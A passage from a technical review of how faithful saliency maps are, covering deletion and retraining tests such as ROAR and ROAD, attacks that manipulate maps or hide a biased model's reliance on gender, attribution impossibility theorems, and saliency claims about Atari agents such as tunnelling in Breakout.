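| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
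| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM's lead over a random order was 0.008, well within the margin of error, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's lead was 0.176, though its score hardly differed between the two methods (0.347 and 0.336). The lead grew almost entirely because deleting patches in a random order destroyed the prediction much more slowly when the model left them out than when they were black.

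The scores for black patches are also close to one third. If a model gave every damaged scan the same three probabilities, whatever they were, its scores would average about one third over the classes, because the probabilities add up to one. The black patches may therefore have made the model's output depend very little on the rest of the scan.

Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout came first and second, or tied, in all four versions of the test, so the figures support a weaker claim than Poolpol and colleagues' conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how one removes the patches. How the patches were removed mattered more for whether the test could distinguish any of the maps from chance. Filling them with the scan's darkest value worked nearly as well as attention masking, so the extreme value of −10 was probably a large part of the problem.

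Part of Grad-CAM's advantage came from computing its maps for a specific class. To compare it fairly with plain attention, the researchers averaged its maps over all three classes, using absolute gradients. Its deletion score under attention masking then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than last-layer attention's 0.407.

Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout had almost equally good scores, but their maps of a breast without a lesion looked noticeably different. In malignant cases, most methods highlighted the lesion, including some with much worse scores. A radiologist who judged the maps by whether they highlighted the lesion would therefore have missed the difference in scores.

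The authors caution that they studied one task and one architecture, and that the ranking may not hold for stronger models. They argue that a map should be faithful to a model however accurate the model is, which is true but doesn't show that the same methods would be faithful to a more accurate model.

### When the damage changes the answer

Blank patches, like the grey square used in occlusion, make an image unlike those the model was trained on, so its confidence may fall because of the damage rather than the missing evidence. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm. A ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, then classified it as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on the pattern of the missing patches. It made such mistakes even when they removed the least important regions.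 Across ImageNet, blacking out random patches skewed the model's predictions towards a few classes, such as "maze" and "carton".

They then removed the top regions according to four LIME maps: the network's own, one from a network of the same design with a different random start, one from a transformer, and a random one. For the ResNet-50, the answer changed at about the same rate whichever map was used. For a transformer that dropped the tokens of removed patches, the answer changed fastest when its own map was used, as it should. LIME relies on blanking patches, so the bias affected the ResNet-50's maps as well as the test. Maps made with different replacement colours agreed little more than random maps did.

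Missing tokens could also be unfamiliar to a transformer that has only seen complete pictures. But when Jain and colleagues retrained the transformer on pictures with half of the patches missing, its behaviour hardly changed, which suggests that it could already handle missing patches. This supports attention masking as the better test for the breast MRI model. Attention masking can't be used on convolutional networks, which need a complete grid of pixels.

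Random deletion can even score better than a real map. In *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of plant diseases, the deletion score was 0.225 for a random order and 0.356 for Grad-CAM, although Grad-CAM did better on insertion (0.932 against 0.902). The study attributes this to the signs of disease covering the whole leaf, so that cutting out one compact region leaves plenty of evidence. That is plausible, but random deletion also speckles the entire leaf with blank pixels, and the curve can't show whether the network lost the evidence or was confused by the speckles.

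### Retraining after deletion

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain") in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. It replaces the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test picture with the average colour, then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures, so that the network is tested on the same kind of picture it was trained on. If accuracy drops, the deleted pixels must have held information that the remaining ones lack.

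When 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet pictures were deleted at random, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent without retraining. Networks trained on the damaged pictures reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the drop came from the first network's failure to handle the damage rather than from lost information.

Several popular methods did worse on this test than random deletion. After the top 90 per cent of pixels were deleted, retrained networks still reached 66.75 per cent accuracy with the gradient map, 68.20 with integrated gradients and 70.38 with guided backpropagation, compared with 63.53 for random deletion. Two methods did far better. Accuracy fell to about 11 per cent with a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging them, and to about 10 per cent with VarGrad, which uses the variance of the gradients.

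The main objection is that the retrained network is a different model. The original network in the gull example told gulls from crows by the sky alone. If the sky is deleted, a new network can learn to recognise the birds, and its accuracy stays high. ROAR would then give a bad score to a map that correctly highlighted the sky. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the problem of redundant features, but reply that deleting more pixels will eventually reveal the redundancy as a sudden drop in accuracy. In the gull example, that drop would come only after the bird had been deleted too, and the map's score would still not reflect that it had correctly identified the sky.

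Their demonstration illustrates the objection. They generated data with 16 features, all affected by a shared disturbance, but only four contained information about the label. They called a ranking that put the 12 uninformative features first the worst possible one. When they deleted those 12 without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, which they took as a failure of the ordinary test. But the best linear model uses those features to subtract the disturbance, so they are suppressors, and that model does depend on them. After retraining, the four informative features were enough. ROAR correctly identified which features contained information about the label, but not which features the original model used.

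### Masks that reveal the class

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another flaw in ROAR. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right. Deleting the pixels that a good map highlights leaves a grey hole exactly where the object was, and the retrained network can get the answer from the hole's position. Accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the good map a bad score.

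The effect is large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a network only on the shapes of the deleted areas in images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on the full pictures.

Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the holes harder to see. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours,

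$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

and adds a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves the equations for all of them together.

Rong and colleagues checked whether deleting the most important pixels first ranked eight attribution methods in the same order as deleting the least important first. When deleted pixels were filled with a fixed colour and the model was retrained, the rank correlation was −0.01, so the two versions of the test did not agree. With the new filling it was 0.61. Retraining also became nearly unnecessary, because the rankings with and without it correlated at 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders of deletion. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of more than an hour. *H-Sets* (2026) chose ROAD because ordinary deletion creates artefacts and ROAR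 takes too much computation.

However, two versions of a test can agree and both be wrong. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD favour blurry maps. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are very similar, so a network can recover much of what scattered deletions remove, but not the contents of a large hole. This may partly explain ROAR's dramatic results for squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad, which tended to delete whole objects, while the other methods deleted pixels all over the picture.

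### Fine-tuning and repainting

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes the network only once, on pictures with parts missing. Those parts are chosen at random, without using any map, so the network can't learn anything about a particular map from the gaps. The test deletes a random selection of the highlighted pixels, never more than the network has learned to handle.

The F-Fidelity paper checked its test by replacing more and more of a map with noise to make a series of maps in a known order of quality. For Grad-CAM maps on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, ROAR ranked the maps in almost exactly the reverse order when it deleted the important pixels, and ordinary deletion did little better. F-Fidelity got the order mostly right, with a correlation of 0.6, and exactly right on another dataset. This check works only if the original map was good,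 because noise can't make a worthless map worse. The fine-tuned network that F-Fidelity uses is also not quite the same as the network the map was meant to explain.

Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, repaint the highlighted regions instead of blanking them. They use the image generator Stable Diffusion to fill the regions with the model's second most likely class, then check whether the model's answer changes to that class. SmoothGrad ranked first for convolutional networks when regions were blanked or blurred, while repainting favoured Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient method. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad had scored well because it highlights scattered pixels, and blanking or blurring those damages a picture more.

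Repainting produces more natural pictures, but it adds evidence as well as removing it. If the generator paints a cat over part of a dog, the model may answer "cat" because of the new cat rather than the loss of the dog. Cohen and colleagues repaint at most half of the picture because beyond that point the generator often adds a second object. They also leave out classes that the generator draws badly, which would matter for breast lesions. They cite the test's agreement with people's preferences as a strength, but people can only judge plausibility.

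### Training a map to pass the test

Despite these problems, deletion and insertion remain standard tests. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) report both for a new variant of Grad-CAM, but warn that the tests use inputs "the model has never seen". Some researchers train a second network to draw maps that score as well as possible on these tests. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) defend this as the principled choice for anyone who accepts the deletion and insertion curves as a definition of faithfulness.

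A high score on a deletion test can prove little about a saliency map. The fastest way to lower a network's confidence may be to break up the picture with scattered deletions, and a map trained for the test could learn to highlight the places to delete. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) recognise this danger for their own method, AHA, in *Learn to Rank*. They write that training on single pixels would let AHA exploit weaknesses of the network, so they delete larger squares of varying size and position, and penalise isolated bright spots. They also describe deletion and insertion as "proxy measures" of quality.

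Schinagl and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of score matters. After three steps of fine-tuning on each picture, AHA had the best deletion score for an ImageNet transformer, 0.122 against 0.142 for the next best method, TIS, and it was slightly ahead on insertion. They also dimmed each picture according to its map, so that only the highlighted parts stayed bright. On this test, for which they had not trained AHA, confidence rose for 42 per cent of pictures with AHA and 46 per cent with TIS. They report that AHA also did well on ROAD and on a comparison with the outlines of objects, but ROAD is another deletion test, and agreement with outlines measures plausibility.

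## Models that predict alike but produce different maps

A deletion test checks one model's map. Researchers can also compare the maps of two models that give the same answer to every picture. With several popular methods, these maps can be made to differ in almost any way.

### Adding the same function to every logit

The softmax formula for the probability of class $c$ is

$$p_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

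Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add an arbitrary function of the picture, $g(x)$, to every logit. The probabilities stay the same because the extra factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{S_c+g}}{\sum_j e^{S_j+g}} = \frac{e^{g}\,e^{S_c}}{e^{g}\sum_j e^{S_j}} = p_c$$

But the gradient of each logit is now $\nabla S_c + \nabla g$, and $g$ can be anything.

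Suppose a network has the logits $S_{\text{cat}} = 3x_1$ and $S_{\text{dog}} = x_1$, where $x_1$ is a pixel on the animal's face, and ignores a pixel $x_2$ in the corner. The gradient map for "cat" is $(3, 0)$. Adding $100x_2$ to both logits leaves every probability unchanged but changes the map to $(3, 100)$, so a viewer might think the network had found a watermark in the corner.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) alters VGG19, a network trained on ImageNet, in a way that changes its logits but not its probabilities. Maps computed from the altered network's logits tended to highlight the upper left corner whatever the class, while maps computed from its probabilities did not change. The axiom that two networks computing the same function must get the same map doesn't rule this out, because the original and altered logits are different functions.

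The obvious reply is to take the gradient of the log-probability instead:

$$\nabla \log p_c = \nabla S_c - \sum_j p_j \nabla S_j$$

The probabilities add up to one, so $\nabla g$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. In the example, both probabilities are one half when $x_1 = 0$. The score for $x_1$ is then $3 - (1.5 + 0.5) = 1$, and the score for $x_2$ is $100 - 100 = 0$. $\nabla g$ also cancels in the difference between two logits, which gives the map for "why husky and not shih-tzu?" *DiffGradCAM* (2025) shows that training can make single-logit maps misleading, and replaces the single logit in Grad-CAM-style maps with the model's full decision.

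Log-probabilities also cause problems when a network is very confident, because their gradient is then close to zero for every pixel and random traces of training can dominate the map. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that adding a tiny, rapid wave, $\epsilon\sin(mx)$, to the log-probability can change its gradient a lot. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the wave changes the log-probability by at most 0.001 but can change the derivative by 10. The two models' predictions no longer match exactly, but no user would notice the difference.

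Nobody adds such functions to an ordinary network, but *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two ordinary training runs could in principle produce the same probabilities and very different logit gradients. Yet the gradient maps of trained networks usually bear some relation to the object in the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a logit also measures how typical the picture is of its class. Its gradient would then show which changes would make the picture more typical. If so, a gull's eye might be bright in the map because gulls have eyes, even if the eye doesn't help separate gulls from crows.

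To test this, they trained several versions of a network on CIFAR-100, some with an extra penalty meant to strengthen or weaken the link between logits and typical pictures. They then generated pictures by raising a class's logit step by step and checked how often an independent classifier recognised the class.

| Training | Accuracy on real pictures | Generated pictures recognised |
|---|---|---|
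| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Link weakened | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Link strengthened | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Large gradients penalised | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The two networks at the bottom had the clearest gradient maps and did best on a deletion test, and the network with the weakened link did worst. Map quality therefore tracked the link with typical pictures rather than accuracy, which was highest for ordinary training. Srinivas and Fleuret do not explain why ordinary training creates the link. They advise against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers, and recommend that deletion tests measure changes in probability or accuracy, because $g$ would distort changes in the logit.

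### Nearly identical pictures with different maps

In Selvaraju and colleagues' "airliner" example, the answer changed but the map stayed on the dog. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, did the reverse and changed the map while the answer stayed the same. They took a photograph $x$, say of a dog, and used the map of another photograph, say of a cat, as the target $h^t$. They then adjusted the dog's pixels in small steps to reduce

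$$\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|f(x') - f(x)\|^2$$

where $h$ is the map, $f$ the network's output and $x'$ the altered photograph. The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second keeps the output where it was.

They did this for 100 photographs with each of six methods, including the gradient map, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP. The changes were hardly visible, the predicted class always stayed the same, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. Yet the resulting maps closely resembled their targets. In one demonstration, the map showed the words "this explanation was manipulated".

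The gradient of a logit can change direction while the logit stays the same. All the pictures that give the logit the same value form a surface in the space of possible pictures, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient in a new direction. In networks with ReLUs, these surfaces are made of flat pieces joined at sharp kinks, so the direction can change abruptly.

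Dombrowski and colleagues smooth the kinks by replacing each ReLU with a softplus function:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

When $z$ moves from −0.01 to 0.01, the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, while the slope of a softplus with $\beta = 1$ moves only from 0.4975 to 0.5025. The gradient's direction can provably change by no more than $\beta C$ times the distance travelled along the surface, where $C$ depends on the weights. A smaller $\beta$ therefore gives a stronger guarantee.

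The defence uses the smoothed network only to draw the map and leaves the classifier unchanged. It largely recovered the original maps and made them harder to manipulate, even for an attacker who knew about it. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but took 10 to 50 times as much computation. A drawback of the defence is that its maps describe a somewhat different network from the classifier. Dombrowski and colleagues also observed that gradient maps look more like guided backpropagation and LRP maps as $\beta$ falls. Since guided backpropagation hardly distinguishes between classes, a map can become more stable without becoming more faithful.

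The manipulated gradient map still correctly shows how very small changes to the altered photograph affect the model's output. But the attack undermines the habit of treating those effects as the reason for the model's answer, since the same changes to a practically identical photograph can have quite different effects.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, tried to make the network itself smoother. They used adversarial training, in which each training picture first undergoes the small change that most increases the network's error. For a model with one layer, $f(x) = H(w^{T}x)$, they derive a bound much like the earlier one:

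$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| \le \sup_z |H''(z)|\;\|w\|^2\;\|x' - x\|$$

On three datasets, adversarial training produced sparser maps that changed less when Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to the pictures. But the maps became less stable by another measure, which compares the change in the map with the change in the logits. To fix this, the researchers added a blurring step after the network's first block. The results for the gradient map were as follows (lower instability is better).

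| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Instability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| ImageNette | Instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |

Blurring reduced instability, though barely on CIFAR-10. The ordinary network was far more accurate and still had the lowest instability on every dataset. The 65 participants in a study rated the maps from the blurred networks as more trustworthy, but those ratings measure how plausible the maps seem. Random noise is also a milder test than a change designed to produce a particular map.

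Targeted attacks remain a problem for newer models. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) uses imperceptible changes to steer the maps of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, without changing its predictions. In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026), researchers attacked 100 pairs of ImageNet pictures and found that a new method, SRD, kept more of the original map than integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP did.

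### A biased model with an innocent map

An attacker can also change the model instead of the pictures. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of a bank that decides on loans using an applicant's gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income. The model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1, so it discriminates heavily against women, and its gradient map reveals this.

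The bank then adds the applicant's taxes as a third input. Everyone pays 40 per cent of their income, so $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes}$ is zero for every applicant, and the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The new weights are 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes. For a man with an income of 1, multiplying the weights by the inputs gives 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −400 for taxes, which makes gender look negligible.

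Images offer far more room for this trick. Photographs make up a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel combinations, just as real applicants all lie where taxes are 40 per cent of income. Training determines what the network does on the sheet but barely constrains how its output changes in directions that lead off it. Suppose the sheet has $d$ dimensions and the whole space has $D$. Anders and colleagues prove that, for any chosen target map, some model agrees with the original on every real picture and has a gradient map whose mean squared error from the target is at most $d/D$, with scores scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. If photographs varied in 1,500 independent ways, the bound for a picture of 150,528 numbers would be about 0.01. They prove similar results for the gradient multiplied by the input and for one form of LRP.

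Researchers retrained networks for digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs so that every map showed the number 42. The maps had a structural similarity (SSIM) of about 0.8 with the target, while accuracy changed by about 0.2 per cent. Randomising the weights also changes maps, but this retraining kept the network's predictions nearly intact. A single retrained network could produce manipulated maps for the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input and integrated gradients at once.

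Their defence keeps only the part of the map that points along the sheet, where the two models must agree. This made the maps of the original and altered networks look alike again. It also made them less noisy, which fits the idea that ordinary training leaves the other directions largely unconstrained. However, the defence requires estimating the directions of the sheet first, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10. Anders and colleagues call this step expensive and challenging for ImageNet.

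An easier check in the loan example is to change only an applicant's gender, which moves the score by 1.8 in both versions of the model. An auditor who can submit test applications will therefore find the discrimination whatever the map looks like, but one who receives only maps from the bank will not.

### Scores that cannot tell rising from falling

These manipulations take some effort. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general result about methods such as integrated gradients and Shapley values, and a model with one pixel is enough to show the idea. Let the baseline be 0 and the pixel's value 1, and compare two models:

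| Pixel value | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f(x) = x$ | 0 | 0.90 | 1 | 1.10 |
| $f(x) = x(3 - 2x)$ | 0 | 1.08 | 1 | 0.88 |

Because of completeness, the only pixel receives an attribution equal to the whole difference between the outputs for the picture and the baseline, which is 1 in both models. But brightening the pixel a little raises the output of the first model and lowers the output of the second. The gradient distinguishes the models because it is 1 for the first and −1 for the second.

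The theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Linearity here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each pixel, a pixel's score depends only on its own function. The theorem also makes two assumptions. First, the pixel can vary within some range around its present value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes that the user cares about, as an all-black baseline usually does. Second, the class of possible models includes functions that behave in a given way inside that range and follow straight lines outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks meet this second condition.

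Now suppose someone uses any rule at all to decide from the map whether the output rises or falls as the pixel gets brighter. Let sensitivity be the rule's lowest probability of answering "falling" across all models in which the output falls, and specificity its lowest probability of answering "rising" across all models in which it rises. Then

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin already achieves ½ + ½, and always answering "falling" achieves 1 + 0. The same limit applies to any other pair of behaviours, such as "changes" and "stays the same".

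The proof constructs models that produce any chosen score for a pixel. It starts with a function that equals $x$ between 0.8 and 1.2, and so rises around 1, and connects this segment by a straight line to some value $c$ at the baseline. The pixel's score is $1 - c$, so setting $c$ to 0, 1 or 6 gives a score of 1, 0 or −5. A function that equals $2 - x$ between 0.8 and 1.2 falls around 1, but the same choices of $c$ give it the same scores. Linearity extends the construction to pictures with many pixels.

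So brightening a pixel with a positive score may not raise the output, and the model may still use a pixel with a score of zero. Integrated gradients scores were arguably meant only to divide up the difference from a baseline, but people use scores like these to predict the effects of changes. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results.

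### From the worst case to trained networks

This worst-case theorem shows that misleading models exist within a rich class, but not that training tends to produce them. A rule could fail badly on a few contrived networks and still work well on most real ones.

Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem is wider. One concerns very simple models that nobody designed to mislead, of the form $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random from a bell curve. They prove that under certain baselines the score at $x = 1$ has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of these models.

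They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of which contain images (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For a sample of pixels, they used the map to predict whether brightening each pixel would raise the output and whether changing it would have an unusually large effect. They checked these predictions by varying the pixel by up to 10 per cent of its range. On the images, predictions from integrated gradients and Shapley values were little better than chance.

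But so did the gradient map, SmoothGrad and LIME, to which the theorem doesn't apply. On tabular data, those three methods sometimes did much better than chance. The image results therefore show that all five methods are bad at predicting the effect of a single pixel, but not that completeness and linearity are the cause. People also rarely read a map one pixel at a time. Someone who sees a bright beak wants to know about the whole beak. The theorem extends to groups of pixels, but this experiment didn't test them.

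Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient correctly detects whether a model responds to a sufficiently small change. It can fail for larger changes, as it did in the saturated two-pixel example.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times. To find out whether a model depends on a watermark, one can change the watermark at random and check whether any change moves the output by more than a chosen amount. If at least a tenth of the possible changes would do so, 22 random tries have a 90 per cent chance of finding one. The test never raises a false alarm for a model that doesn't respond to any of the changes. For a watermark of ten pixels, and a model whose output can't change too steeply, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect more than 90 per cent of cases in which a 5 per cent change in the pixels moves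 the output by more than 1 per cent. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the method won't work for searching a whole photograph blindly. It also doesn't replace saliency maps as a way to find what to test, as in the horse study, where the map highlighted the copyright tag and edits then tested whether the model relied on it.

### Later results about axioms and rankings

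If completeness and linearity are compatible with such different behaviour, one might try adding more axioms. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the usual ones are already too restrictive. They add the requirement that an input with no effect on the model gets a score of zero, and use a stronger form of linearity that covers any weighted sum of models. Every method that satisfies all three then gives

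$$\text{scores} = \nabla f(x) \odot (x - x') + \text{remainder}$$

where $x'$ is the baseline and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. For a linear model the remainder is zero, so all such methods agree. For $x(3 - 2x)$ at 1, the first term is −1 and the remainder is 2, which gives the score of 1 from before. Under a further continuity condition, they bound the remainder by a quantity that grows with the curvature of the model and the number of inputs, so the bound says little about a sharply curved network with 150,528 inputs.

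This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, because the axioms can nearly determine a smooth model's map without the map determining how the model behaves. Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only the linearity axiom and build their scores up from very simple functions. Sarpong and Commey treat the choice between maps as a modelling decision, since asking which of two maps is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

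Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different limit, which concerns retraining. Suppose two inputs carry nearly the same information, and two equally good models rely on them in opposite orders. A faithful ranking must follow each model, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. The only way out is to leave the two inputs tied. The program Lean has checked the proof. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68 per cent had rankings that were unstable in this way. (Their paper describes Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, which is a mistake, since integrated gradients has both.)

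Caraker and colleagues experiment mostly on tables of data and rankings of inputs over a whole dataset, but neighbouring pixels also carry much the same information. They recommend averaging the scores of 25 or more retrained models and reporting ties. This gives a steadier account of what models trained on the data tend to use, but it is less helpful to someone auditing one particular network, which may depend on a watermark that most of the others ignore.

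*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any explanation much simpler than a model must disagree with it on some inputs, although an explanation for a small neighbourhood of inputs can be far simpler than one for the whole model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) studies when people can learn anything substantial from an explanation about the function a model computes. The answer depends on the class of functions the model is known to belong to. In the one-pixel example, a user who knows that the model has the form $f(x) = ax$ can conclude from a score of 1 at $x = 1$ that $a$ is 1, which determines the whole model. If the user knows only that the model is some quadratic function, the same score is compatible with any slope.

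## The tunnel in Breakout: testing a causal story read from a map

Researchers also draw saliency maps for agents, programs that choose a series of actions, such as moves in a video game. People tend to read these maps as evidence of a strategy, which assumes much more than reading a bright spot on a bird as "beak". The best-known example comes from the Atari game Breakout. The player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and each brick the ball hits disappears and earns points. If the player clears a narrow column, the ball can fly through this tunnel and bounce between the ceiling and the top of the wall, quickly removing many bricks.

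In 2015 Google DeepMind presented the deep Q-network (DQN), a type of agent that learned Atari games from the screen pixels and the score. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, counted the tunnel among the DQN's "surprisingly far-sighted strategies". Such agents do make tunnels, but this doesn't show that they aim to, because an agent that merely tends to return the ball to the same part of the wall will also eventually knock a hole through it.

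### Maps made by blurring

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, looked for the strategy with a method similar to occlusion. Their agents used a network with two kinds of output: a logit for each possible action (the actor) and an estimate of future reward (the critic). The method blurs one small spot of a frame and runs the network again. If $I$ is the frame, $A$ a blurred copy of it, and $M$ a soft-edged spot that fades from 1 at its centre to 0, the altered frame is

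$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + A \odot M$$

The score for that spot is half the sum of the squared changes in the actor's logits:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \big(S_a(I) - S_a(I')\big)^2$$

where $a$ runs over the actions. The program repeats this for every fifth pixel across and down, and draws a second map from changes in the critic's estimate. Blurring the ball makes its position less certain without adding the sharp edges of a grey square. But the score doesn't show which action gained or lost. It can even be high when nothing about the choice has changed. If a blur raised the logits of four actions by 2 each, the score would be 8, yet the agent would choose exactly as before.

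In Breakout, the critic's map was nearly blank until shortly before the agent began to tunnel. Twenty frames later, the map was bright at the far left of the wall and stayed bright there for the next 70 frames. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent enters a "tunneling mode" within a single frame and leaves it when the tunnel is finished.

The researchers also tested whether the maps could reveal a shortcut they had planted. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, showing the move a strong player would make, and trained agents to copy that player. Control agents saw random hints, so they had to rely on the game itself. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the maps clearly highlighted the hints only for the agents that relied on them.

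Thirty-one students then watched videos of one agent of each kind, first without maps and then with them, and said which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Students' choice | Agent that used the hints | Control agent | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos alone | 15 | 11 | 5 |
| Videos with maps | 8 | 18 | 5 |

With maps, 21 students also correctly named the hint pixels as the first agent's main source of information. The maps probably helped, but as in the husky study, everyone saw the same material twice and there was no comparison group. The hints were also easy to identify because they always appeared in the same place and had no other role in the game. It is much harder to recognise that an agent is planning a tunnel than that it uses a row of pixels.

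### Forty-six claims about agents

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) looked at 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps to support a total of 46 claims about agents. In every claim, researchers took the bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. They gave further experimental evidence for only three. In one of these, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet beside a path it had taken in training. The agent ignored the pellet and carried on as before.

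Some of the other claims would be hard to test. One was that an agent playing Seaquest, a submarine game, noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues point out that it is unclear what observation could disprove this. Their list also includes two readings of tunnels from a single paper. For one agent, the researchers took a bright spot at the end of a finished tunnel to mean that the agent saw shooting through the tunnel as a good strategy. For another, they speculated that the agent had no concept of a tunnel and just hit wherever it had managed to hit before.

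### Changing the pixels or changing the game

Atrey and colleagues explain the problem with a causal diagram. The game keeps a hidden state, such as the positions of the ball and bricks, and a drawing program turns this state into pixels. The network turns the pixels into logits, which determine the action, and the action changes the game's state. A viewer sees the screen, the map and the agent's behaviour, and works backwards to infer what the agent learned.

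Saliency methods change the pixels after the game has drawn them. No state of the game produces a half-blurred ball, so the frame may be as unfamiliar to the network as a scan with blank patches. Blurring also doesn't change the game itself. The tunnel stays in the same place, so the map can't show what the agent would do if the tunnel were somewhere else.

The paper distinguishes three kinds of intervention:

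| Intervention | Pixels change | Game state changes | Concept of interest changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Yes | No | No | Adding noise to a frame |
| Semantics-preserving | Yes | Yes | No | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| "Fat-hand" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Moving the player to a new position |

In research on causation, a "fat-hand" intervention is one that accidentally changes more than intended, as a thick finger presses two keys at once. Whether an intervention preserves the meaning depends on the concept. For example, sliding all the bricks sideways preserves the tunnel but changes its distance from the paddle, which matters if the agent has learned about that distance.

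Editing photographs showed whether the horse classifier relied on a watermark, but editing a game requires access to its state, which the original Atari programs don't provide. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019), in *Toybox*, therefore rewrote three of the games so that a researcher can pause play, move a brick or an enemy, and resume. Atrey and colleagues used two of these games, Breakout and Amidar, with agents trained using a method called A2C. They drew gradient maps, blur-based maps and object maps. Object maps measure the effect of painting over a whole object in the background colour.

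### Moving the tunnel

Atrey and colleagues recommend stating claims in a fixed form so that they can be tested: certain things are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which produces a certain behaviour. For Breakout, the claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, which leads it to hit the ball towards the tunnel. If this is true, moving the tunnel should move the bright area on the map and make the agent aim at the new location.

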